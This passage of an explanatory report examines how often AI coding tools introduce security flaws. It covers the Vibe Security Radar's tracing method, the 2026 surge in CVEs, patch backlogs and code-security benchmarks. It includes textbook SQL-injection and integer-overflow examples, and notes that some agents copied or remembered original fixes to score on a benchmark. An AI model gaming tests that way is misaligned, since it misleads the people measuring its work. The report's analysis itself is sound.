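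To find out whether an AI tool wrote that check, the Radar's software starts by collecting advisories in bulk from GitHub's database and from OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. It then looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, using links in the advisory or in the NVD's entry. If there are none, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the vulnerability's number. Only 24% of the advisories have a fix that the software can trace, and the rest are dropped.

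Next, the software compares the code before and after the fix. It uses Git's "blame" function to find the commit that last changed each line the fix removed or rewrote. Researchers call this the SZZ method, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. In the OpenClaw case, the fix had to stop the program from accepting display names, so it probably removed or changed the line that compared them. The commit that introduced that line is then the suspected source of the vulnerability.

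Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which turns all its commits into one and can hide which of them involved an AI tool. According to the README of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, the software handles this by retrieving the original commits from GitHub.

The software then checks the suspect commit for an AI signature, such as a line naming an AI tool as co-author or a bot's email address. It ignores the bots that many projects use for routine tasks like updating packages. For CVE-2026-32021, the dashboard lists Claude Code as the AI tool.

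A signature alone is weak evidence that an AI tool caused the flaw, because the tool may have changed something harmless in the same file. So a language model first identifies the flaw from the fix, then assesses whether the signed commit caused it. The README describes a quick screening followed by a longer investigation, in which an AI agent can search the repository with up to 50 tool calls. The Vibe Security Radar's methodology page says this assessment uses a lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but the OpenClaw entry and the other recent ones are labeled "GPT-5.4 High", so the project has apparently switched to a stronger model.

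The agent has to decide whether AI-written code "helped" cause the vulnerability. This is a looser standard than the one in the dashboard's description, which is that AI-generated code introduced the vulnerability.

### How reliable is the tracing?

The SZZ method assumes that the lines a fix removes are the lines that caused the problem. Suppose the theatre's refund page never checks whether the visitor is a member of staff. The fix adds a check and removes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, collected fixes for 557 recent vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and 87 of them (16%) removed no lines. Fixes also often contain unrelated edits, such as reformatting, and tracing those edits leads to commits that didn't cause the vulnerability.

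Moving code between files causes a different tracing error. *VICBench* (Lu, Han et al., 2026) describes a flaw that let pac4j, a Java security library, accept login tokens without a valid signature. A developer introduced the flaw in August 2016, somebody moved the code to a new file in November 2018, and the project fixed the flaw in December 2021. Two automated methods attributed the flaw to the 2018 commit because Git's blame function can't follow code from one file to another. If an AI tool had moved the code, the tracing would have attributed to AI a mistake that a person made two years earlier.

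Researchers have measured how often such errors happen by identifying the right commit for each flaw, usually by hand, and comparing it with the method's answer. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) instead used the Linux kernel, whose developers often record which commit caused the bug they are fixing.

| Method | Tested on | Right commits found | Blamed commits that were right | Source |
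|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 557 CVEs, C and C++ | 42% | 18% | Qi and colleagues |
| V-SZZ, adapted to vulnerabilities | The same 557 CVEs | 59% | 24% | Qi and colleagues |
| D-SZZ, which can handle fixes that only add lines | The same 557 CVEs | 73% | 29% | Qi and colleagues |
| LLM4SZZ, which uses a language model | 100 CVEs, Python, Java and C++ | 57% | 31% | Lu and colleagues |
| Original SZZ | 200 Linux bugs | 60% | 49% | Risse and Böhme |
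| AI agent | The same 200 Linux bugs | 81% | 82% | Risse and Böhme |

The agent did much better than the other methods, but this was partly because its test was easier. Even the original SZZ method was right far more often on the Linux bugs than on the recent CVEs.

The agent works by searching. In one case, a fix only added a check for a missing value before a function ran. The agent took the function's name from the commit message, searched the project's history for it, and found the commit that had created the function. When Risse and Böhme put newer language models into LLM4SZZ, its results hardly changed, so a better model was not enough on its own. *MAS-SZZ* (2026), which uses several agents to trace vulnerabilities, also reports large gains over the older methods.

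The agent that does the Radar's final investigation resembles these agents, so its verdicts are probably much better than one would expect from the 18% in the table. But it reviews only cases already traced to a commit with an AI signature. It can clear a commit that was wrongly blamed, but it can't recover a case that was wrongly traced to a person's commit instead of the AI tool's.

Most tracing errors make the count too low, because most commits carry no AI signature and a wrongly blamed commit usually drops out of it. The errors that do reach the agent probably make the count too high. Recent commits are the most likely to have an AI signature, and Qi and colleagues found that some tracing methods tend to choose commits too close to the fix.

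The README gives an accuracy figure only for the quick screening, which is right about 80% of the time when it lets a case through. If the longer investigation removed none of the mistakes, about 16 of the 78 cases would be wrong, but it presumably removes many of them.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* to find the commits that introduced 265 vulnerabilities in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They considered automatic tracing too unreliable to use alone. For most cases, they ran the same attack on the program before the suspect commit, just after it, and after the repair. The attack had to work on the second version and fail on the other two. Executable checks settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48. Doing the same for 78 cases would be manageable and would show how many of the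 Radar's verdicts are right.

### What a signature can and can't reveal

The Radar's methodology page lists 40 AI coding tools whose signatures the software looks for. According to Zhao, Claude Code "always leaves a signature", but the suggestions GitHub Copilot makes as a developer types leave no trace. Developers can also delete a signature.

Even a genuine signature applies to a whole commit, not to individual lines. A developer might write the faulty check herself, ask Claude Code to write the tests, and commit everything together. The signature would be the same if Claude Code had written all of it. The Radar's agent can examine what the commit changed, but Git doesn't record who typed which line.

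Zhao's team wants to recognise AI-written code without signatures, by how it names variables, structures functions and handles errors. Some evidence suggests this could work. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 examples to train a program to tell which of five coding agents had submitted a pull request. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of identifications that are correct, was 97.2%.

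That score is less useful to the Radar than it appears. Every pull request in the data came from an AI agent, so the program learned to tell agents from one another but not from people. It also recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, and mistook most of the rest for those of another agent, Devin. The data included only 458 examples from Claude Code, compared with 21,793 from OpenAI's Codex. The most useful clue by far was whether commit messages ran over several lines. A developer who takes code from an AI tool but writes her own commit message removes that clue, and this is the sort of case the Radar misses.

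Ghaleb cites an earlier study that separated ChatGPT's code from human code with 93% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, many of the flagged commits could be human-written if people wrote most of the commits. Suppose a detector examines 11,000 commits that introduced flaws, that AI tools wrote 5% of them, and that the detector is right 93% of the time for both kinds. It would correctly flag about 510 AI-written commits and wrongly flag about 730 human ones. The resulting count would be much larger than the Radar's, but more than half of the commits in it would be human-written. Relying on co-author lines misses many AI-written commits but produces few false positives, because those lines rarely appear by accident.

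### Why Claude Code comes out on top

The Cloud Security Alliance's note mistakenly attributes 27 of the 74 cases to Claude Code. Those 27 cases are from March alone. The Register gives the full breakdown for that month: 27 for Claude Code, four for GitHub Copilot, two for Devin, and one each for Aether and Cursor, 35 in total. The Radar had also linked two vulnerabilities to Claude Code in August 2025, so Claude Code's total must be at least 29.

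Claude Code accounted for 77% of the March cases, but that doesn't mean it writes less secure code than the other tools. A tool that always signs its work will appear in the count more often than one that seldom does, even if they produce the same number of flaws. In *Bad Vibes*, Georgia Tech's April 2026 announcement, Zhao says that Claude Code and Copilot dominate partly because they "leave the clearest signatures".

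Claude Code is also very widely used, and one project, OpenClaw, adds a lot to its total. Five of the dashboard's ten most recent entries are OpenClaw flaws linked to Claude Code. If OpenClaw's developers had preferred Cursor, the ranking might look quite different, even though the tools would be no better or worse.

A fair ranking would need to compare tools on similar projects that had received equally thorough security reviews. It would also need to account for how much code each tool had written in those projects, including code without a signature.

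### Two shares, and neither is a flaw rate

The 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories. But the software could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200, and could not have found an AI tool in the rest. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories it could trace.

The second figure is the fairer one, but both are shares of known vulnerabilities. Calculating a flaw rate would also require knowing how much AI-written and human-written code the same projects contain. Zhao told The Register that the cases are a lower bound and not a ratio, because code in which the software finds no AI signature wasn't necessarily written by a person.

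He also argued that the low count must reflect blind spots. Claude Code alone accounts for over 4% of public commits, he said, so if AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he did not find credible.

The conclusion is probably right, but the gap is smaller than the argument implies. AI's share of the advisories with a traceable fix is 0.7%, about a sixth of Claude Code's 4% share of commits. Part of that gap is due to delay. Vulnerabilities can stay hidden for years, as the one in pac4j did for more than five, so many of the flaws reported in early 2026 must date from before coding agents existed. Claude Code also reached 4% of commits only near the end of the period, and many of its commits may be in small personal projects that no security researcher will examine. AI's share of reported vulnerabilities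 would therefore lag behind its share of commits even if every AI-written flaw carried a signature.

The README calls the count "a strict lower bound" on AI's role. Some of the 78 verdicts may be wrong, so the bound isn't strict, but the missed cases almost certainly outnumber the mistaken ones, and the figure can reasonably be read as a minimum. It counts cases where AI was involved, and a person working without AI might have made the same mistakes. One entry is a weakness in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that lets an attacker with physical access to a chip disturb its calculations and extract secret keys. Many human programmers would not have thought to defend against this attack.

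### Is the true number five to ten times higher?

Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. His main evidence is OpenClaw. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the project has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but that its developers have removed most of the AI traces. The Radar can confirm only about 20 cases.

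If AI-written code caused all 300, the true number for OpenClaw would be 15 times the confirmed one. A multiplier of five to ten would mean AI caused 100 to 200 of them, which seems cautious for a project that relies heavily on vibe coding.

OpenClaw's multiplier is hard to apply to other projects. If all 300 OpenClaw advisories count, that project alone raises the Radar's total from 74 to about 354, close to the bottom of Zhao's range of 400 to 700. The total would reach 400 if the other projects, which have 54 confirmed cases between them, had about 100 real ones. It would reach 700 if they had about 400, more than seven times the confirmed number. The multiplier could be close to one in a project that leaves AI tools' signatures in place, and far higher than ten where developers mostly use Copilot's inline suggestions.

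The count also leaves out advisories without a traceable fix, a second gap unrelated to missing signatures. If those advisories involved AI as often as the others, the count would grow from 78 to about 325. That is a big assumption, because many of them may concern commercial products whose code and history are private. Still, missing fixes alone could account for a multiplier of four or more.

So the lower end of Zhao's range is plausible, and OpenClaw might account for most of it. The upper end is a guess about projects the Radar has little information on, and the real number could be higher. Even 700 cases would be about 1.5% of the advisories the Radar has scanned.

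### Why the count rose

| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2025, from May | About 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026, to the 20th | 35 |

The March figure covers only 20 days, so cases were arriving at about three times February's daily rate. Overall growth in CVEs explains little of this increase. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* reports that NVD submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier, whereas the Radar's count rose nearly sixfold in two months.

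OpenClaw explains more of the rise. Suppose that 15 of its 20 or so confirmed cases came out in March and the other five in February. Without them, the monthly counts would be 6, 10 and 20, so they would still more than triple, but OpenClaw would account for about half of the increase. Cases from one project also tend to arrive together, so one careful audit can change the trend when counts are this small. A researcher who finds a faulty list of permitted senders in one of OpenClaw's chat plug-ins will naturally check the others, and the dashboard shows a second such flaw, in the plug-in for Synology Chat.

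Zhao sees a wider danger in this kind of repetition because millions of developers use the same models, so an attacker who finds a mistake in one AI-written project can search thousands of others for it. The two OpenClaw flaws are consistent with this, but they come from a single codebase, and human programmers also repeat mistakes within a codebase.

The count would also rise if developers switched from Copilot's inline suggestions to Claude Code, because their AI use would become visible to the Radar. This would happen even if AI wrote the same amount of their code, with the same number of flaws. Improvements to the Radar are a less likely cause, because the standard command in its README scans everything since May 2025, so a better detector would add cases to the earlier months too.

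AI tools are writing much more code, and more of it without close supervision. Zhao told The Register that a year earlier most developers used AI for autocomplete, and now people are "vibe coding entire projects, shipping code they've barely read". Less careful reading could also raise the rate of flaws, but a count of cases can't separate that effect from the growth in volume.

The growth of signed, AI-written code and the attention to OpenClaw are together enough to explain the rise, without any decline in code quality. The typical case was also not unusually severe. The dashboard rates 43 of the 78 vulnerabilities (55%) as critical or high. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 51% of all CVEs with a known severity in November 2026 were in those two groups.

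## The doubling of all recorded CVEs in 2026

Georgia Tech's data end in March 2026, just before the CVE catalogue as a whole began to grow much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives totals from the tracking site CVE.ICU of 48,150 for all of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 up to 14 November. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by about the same date. By either count, the total had at least doubled with more than six weeks of the year left.

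Few forecasters expected so many CVEs. In February, FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). The mid-November total was 64% above that median but still inside the interval. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA cited a projection of 96,000 for the year in late September. The catalogue passed that figure within two months. If the pace since September continued, the year would end with roughly 120,000 CVEs, around the top of FIRST's interval.

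Nearly all of the rise came after April. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, put the first four months 6,420 CVEs, or 46%, above forecast, which implies about 20,300 in all. Combined with CVE.ICU's totals, that gives these averages:

| Period | CVEs per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 |
| January to April 2026 | 5,100 |
| May to mid-November 2026 | 12,000 |

When the Cloud Security Alliance announced a CVE surge on 4 April, the number of recorded CVEs was growing only about a quarter faster than in 2025.

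Gamblin, one of FIRST's forecasters, attributed the early excess almost entirely to two organisations that had scaled up dramatically, not to software becoming less secure. He measured his 46% against a forecast of 43,757 for the year, which was well below FIRST's published median. His revised total of 65,632 was only 10% above that median. By mid-year, FIRST's team was attributing the rise to AI-assisted discovery as well as changes in reporting, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

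### Why so many flaws came to light

Loupia reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI. This fits the timing of Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI then both launched efforts to search important software with such models. Epoch AI (2026) looked at 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. In July, these organisations published about 2,500 CVEs of high or critical severity, around five times the monthly record before the announcement. Epoch AI cautions that growing interest in hunting for bugs may explain part of the increase.

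Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October release, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier, bringing the year's total to over 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Most of the jump must come from better searching, because Microsoft's programmers can hardly have started writing ten times as many flaws within a year, though some of the flaws may be in recent code. Microsoft accounts for only about 5% of the year's CVEs, so the doubling must have many other sources.

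More people are also searching for vulnerabilities. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), the number of people reporting vulnerabilities on GitHub more than doubled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of reports quadrupled. Each person therefore reported up to twice as many flaws on average.

Existing software contained many undiscovered vulnerabilities. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, spent two months running AI agents on 3,915 open-source projects. The agents read each project's code and history, proposed possible flaws, wrote a working attack for each promising one and replayed it in a clean environment. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which only 85 matched anything in public records. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against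 such flaws, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but a working attack is much stronger evidence than a scanner's alert.

Earlier automated tools were poorly suited to finding most of these flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program large amounts of unusual input and waits for it to crash. It can find memory errors, but it won't detect that the theatre's refund page never checks who is requesting the refund. Only 8% of Unit 42's findings were of kinds that fuzzers are good at finding. Many of the others were missing permission checks or similar logic errors.

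The search was also far from complete. When Unit 42 ran several models on the same 14 projects, the most productive one found 235 flaws, 185 of which no other model found. Even the least productive found 93 that all the others missed.

Some of the flaws are much older than any AI coding tool, so people must have written them. Anthropic's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, according to longform.social. But these two cases don't show what share of this year's CVEs come from old code.

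The claim that AI found most of the flaws is also an estimate. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck could identify only 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of the year. The real share is probably much higher, since researchers can use AI tools without mentioning it. The case for AI discovery therefore rests more on timing and on reports from companies such as Microsoft than on a direct count.

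### How much could AI-written code have added?

Zhao's highest estimate was about 700 AI-introduced cases in open-source software. That is 0.7% of the 2026 total so far, or 1.4% of the increase over 2025. To account for even half of the increase, AI-written code would have to have caused about 25,000 of this year's CVEs, roughly 35 times Zhao's estimate.

His estimate covers a different period, so a tougher test starts from the Vibe Security Radar's busiest month. The Radar recorded 35 cases in 20 days of March, a rate of about 54 for the full month. Multiplying by ten to allow for missed cases gives 540 a month, still less than 5% of the monthly average since May.

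These comparisons make it unlikely that AI-written code was the main cause of the doubling, but they can't put an upper limit on its contribution. The Radar misses flaws that have no AI signature or no traceable fix, and its data stop before most of the rise. Its count roughly doubled each month from January to March, and the published data can't rule out that it kept doubling, which would have brought it to thousands of cases a month by October.

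AI can also both introduce a flaw and discover it. One tool may have written the theatre's greeting page in 2025, and another may find the flaw in 2026. The resulting CVE would reflect both better searching and a flaw that AI introduced.

### Attackers use only a small share

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The percentage fell because the number of published CVEs grew faster than the number exploited. Compared with the previous six months, exploited CVEs rose by 10% and published CVEs by 45%, The Next Web reports. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026).

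Attackers have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI found, or 1.3%, so they seem no more interested in these than in other flaws. If they exploited AI-written flaws at a similar rate, they would have exploited about ten of Zhao's 700 cases.

The low percentage may rise for recent flaws, because evidence of an attack often arrives months after a CVE is published. The number of attacked flaws is also growing. Greig reports that Google's researchers, who count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck does, found 141 between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

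Attackers are also getting faster. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to study patches and work out which flaw each one repairs. They also describe a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. By contrast, the industry takes an average of 55 days to install a patch, according to Unit 42.

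### The backlog of repairs

Before anyone can install a patch, someone has to write one. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives outside organisations access to its models so that they can search software for flaws, and Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the results. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger as of 2 November 2026. His count appears in Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*:

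| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates and withdrawn findings | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only 4% of the findings in the ledger are marked as fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

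The ledger probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists more fixes for the same date, 629 out of 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. Garrity himself has linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can also use the models to repair their own products quietly, and those fixes never appear in the ledger. But even on Anthropic's figures, seven out of eight reported findings have no patch. Some of these may not need one, because Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers and warns that they may include false positives.

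People can't check the findings as fast as AI produces them. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. In October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and it now lets open-source maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

That moves much of the work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck lists, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. He confirmed a far smaller share than the 94% that the security firms confirmed, though one project is weak evidence about the rest.

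A backlog like this delays repairs regardless of who wrote the code. Suppose the theatre project's volunteers receive forty AI-generated reports in a week, one of them about the flaw in the greeting page. They have to investigate each report to find out whether it is real, which delays the greeting page's repair. Any extra code that AI tools help the project produce will probably add flaws to the same queue.

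During the delay, somebody else may find the flaw. Most of the 85 Unit 42 findings that matched public records appeared in those records two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them, which suggests that others are scanning the same projects. Attackers could be scanning them too. Garrity sees the same pattern in the ledger, where the number of duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says many of the duplicates repeat Anthropic's own findings, so they are weaker evidence that others are finding the same flaws.

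Large companies can cope better, as Microsoft showed by issuing 1,400 fixes in one month. But their customers then have more patches to install. Krebs on Security reports that the large releases are straining corporate security teams, which often test updates before rolling them out. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra suggests starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws that had appeared in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by October.

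### The backlog in the catalogue

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has also fallen behind. NIST, the standards agency that runs it, used to aim to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth said in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST moved the unanalysed CVEs from before 1 March into a "Not Scheduled" category. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST also stopped routinely scoring CVEs that already had a score from the organisation that assigned the CVE number. That organisation is sometimes the software's maker, so fewer flaws now get an independent rating.

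The CVE catalogue will probably keep growing even if new code doesn't get worse. Anthropic's and Unit 42's findings total about 52,000, more than all the CVEs published in 2025. Some are duplicates or false alarms, but most don't have a CVE number yet.

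## Veracode's tests of code-writing models

Laboratory tests can show how often a model writes insecure code, at least for the tasks in the test, while CVE counts can't. The Cloud Security Alliance based its warning that 45% of AI-generated samples fail on tests by the scanning company Veracode, which has repeated them several times since. In the latest round, from 29 October 2026, 18 models passed 62% of the tasks on average, up from 56% in July, according to Veracode (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the weakest models scored between 44% and 50%.

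### One task and two answers

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes a set of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of weakness. In each task, the model has to fill in the missing part of a single function, using a comment that describes what that part should do. Veracode gave the tasks to more than 100 models for the first report.

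Two of the weaknesses are SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The third, log injection, lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. A theatre customer might type a name followed by a line break and "refund approved", and those last two words would look like a separate entry in the log. The fourth is the use of an outdated or broken encryption method.

The instructions don't mention security because, Veracode says, programmers usually focus on what the code should do and don't always realise that a request has security implications.

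One of the Python tasks takes a user's ID and looks up that user in a database. A model could fill the gap like this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)
```

If somebody enters `7`, the database returns user 7. But if somebody enters `7 OR 1=1`, the database treats the extra words as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every user. This version is safe:

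```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the ID. The database treats whatever goes there as a value to look up, never as part of the command, so `7 OR 1=1` matches nobody.

Veracode runs its static analysis tool on each answer to look for the weakness that the task could produce. The security pass rate is the share of answers in which the tool doesn't find it. Veracode checks that the code compiles but not that it does what the task asks, so a model could pass by leaving out the database query. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such answers extremely rare.

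The tool may also fail some safe answers. Veracode chose weaknesses that its tool detects accurately, but the tool is not "path sensitive", meaning it doesn't distinguish between the routes a program can take. Suppose a model wrote code that stops if the ID contains anything except digits, and otherwise joins the ID to the command as in the first version. An attacker couldn't exploit that code, but the tool might still flag it. Checks like this, placed earlier in the code, were a common cause of false alerts in the CodeQL study by Sajadi and colleagues.

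### Two easy weaknesses and two hard ones

The average pass rate depends far more on the type of weakness than on anything else Veracode has measured:

| Weakness | First report, 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 13% |

For the first two weaknesses, the safe choice is always right. A programmer can use the question mark in every database query without knowing where the ID came from. For the other two, Veracode argues, the model has to work out which values an outsider controls, and a single function often doesn't show which ones those are. The name on the theatre's greeting page, for example, might come from the web address or from a fixed list of staff.

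So the design of the test accounts for some of the low scores. A cautious programmer could clean every value, but cleaning a value twice can garble it. A customer called "Smith & Sons" would then see `Smith &amp; Sons` on the page.

In October, models passed 31% of the Java tasks and between 57% and 64% of the tasks in each of the other three languages. Veracode suspects that models learned from a lot of old Java code, some of it written before programmers recognised SQL injection as a problem. The Java average has risen slowly from 28.5% in the first report.

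Because each weakness has 20 tasks, a model that passes every SQL and cryptography task and fails the rest scores exactly 50%. This probably explains why six of the 11 models in the July 2026 round scored between 50% and 53%. If the October round used the same 80 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol must each have passed at least 18 of the 40 harder tasks (45%) to reach 73% overall. That pass rate is about three times the average in the table. The best models have therefore made real progress on the hard weaknesses, even though Veracode describes the October gains as "low-hanging fruit".

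Vonk found that Veracode's averages are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but October's figures for the four separate weaknesses average only 50%. The first report was inconsistent too, giving an overall average of 55% although small, medium and large models each averaged about 51%. Perhaps Veracode calculates the headline figure from the newest models and the breakdowns from every model it has tested. If so, the older models would hide much of the recent progress in the breakdowns, and the flat figure for log injection would be weak evidence about the newest models.

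### Progress since 2025

| Round | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | Not given |
| October 2025 | 57% | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | Not given |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

The October 2025 average is calculated from the 20 scores that Veracode listed, and the spring figure comes from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

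The best score has hardly moved in a year. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% a year before the latest high of 73%, and one percentage point is about one task out of 80. Veracode announced that the 73% broke "the previous high of 68%", although its *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a summary of the July results, mentions GPT-5 Mini's 72%.

Vonk cautions that part of the rise in the average may come from the change in the models tested, which numbered 11 in July and 18 in October. Comparing successive models from the same company avoids that problem. Claude Opus 4 scored 50% in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026, according to Underhill's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October. Over the same year, OpenAI's best score went from 72% to 68% and then to 73%. Anthropic's models therefore caught up with OpenAI's,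 which had made their big gain earlier.

Larger models have only a small advantage. In July, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 53%, while medium and small models averaged 51%. In October, large models averaged 55% and small models 51%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that specialised coding models did no better than general ones in July.

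Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56% in July, compared with 51% for other models. The gap was wider within the GPT-5 family in October 2025, when GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review. That may explain the gap, but OpenAI could also have trained the two models differently in other ways.

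### Agents working in real projects

Veracode tests models on their own and gives them one attempt at each gap. Many developers now use agents, which can read a whole project, run its tests and correct their own mistakes. An agent could check where a name comes from before printing it on a page, so Veracode's scores might make current tools look worse than they are.

SusVibes, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, gives agents that opportunity. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with security flaws that open-source Python projects had already fixed. For each flaw, they removed the affected feature from the project and wrote a description of what it should do. The agent must then rebuild the feature. One set of tests checks whether it works, and a hidden set checks whether the old flaw has returned.

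One task comes from GitPython, a package for controlling the version-tracking program Git. The agent must write a function that copies a code repository. Some of Git's options can make it run other programs, so the function must reject unsafe ones. A version without that check can copy repositories correctly and still fail the security tests.

The best combination of model and agent that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-Agent, produced a working and secure solution for 11.8% of the 186 tasks. Across all the agents, 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure.

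The security company Endor Labs has since run SusVibes on newer commercial agents. In April, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reported a best score of 17.3% for working and secure solutions. By June, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 had reached 24.0% (Compagna, *Recall, not reasoning*, 2026). Compagna corrected some scores because agents had copied or remembered the original fixes.

Cursor with GPT-5.5 produced working code in 84.9% of tasks, and about 72% of its working solutions were insecure. The same model in OpenAI's Codex agent produced working code in only 62.6% of tasks, but its solutions were secure in almost as many tasks, 22.4%. Running tests evidently helps agents make code work more than it helps them make code secure, which makes sense because the tests they can see don't check for the flaw.

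### Proving flaws with a solver

Veracode counts code as passing if its scanner can't detect the flaws in it. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried to avoid this problem by proving mathematically that flaws exist. They gave each of seven models 500 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a C function that reads a list of numbers from a file. Their tool, COBALT, looks for risky patterns in the code and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions.

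Suppose a program has to store *n* numbers of four bytes each. It asks the computer for 4*n* bytes of memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest possible value is 2³² − 1, and larger results wrap round to zero and start again. Z3 looks for a value of *n* that makes the requested amount come out too small. One such value is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1:

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4.

The program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion numbers there. The extra numbers overwrite other parts of its memory, which can crash the program or sometimes let an attacker take control of it.

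COBALT flagged at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the outputs. The rate ranged from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic, the category that includes errors like the one above. Veracode's similar figure from July, 56%, is the share of outputs that passed.

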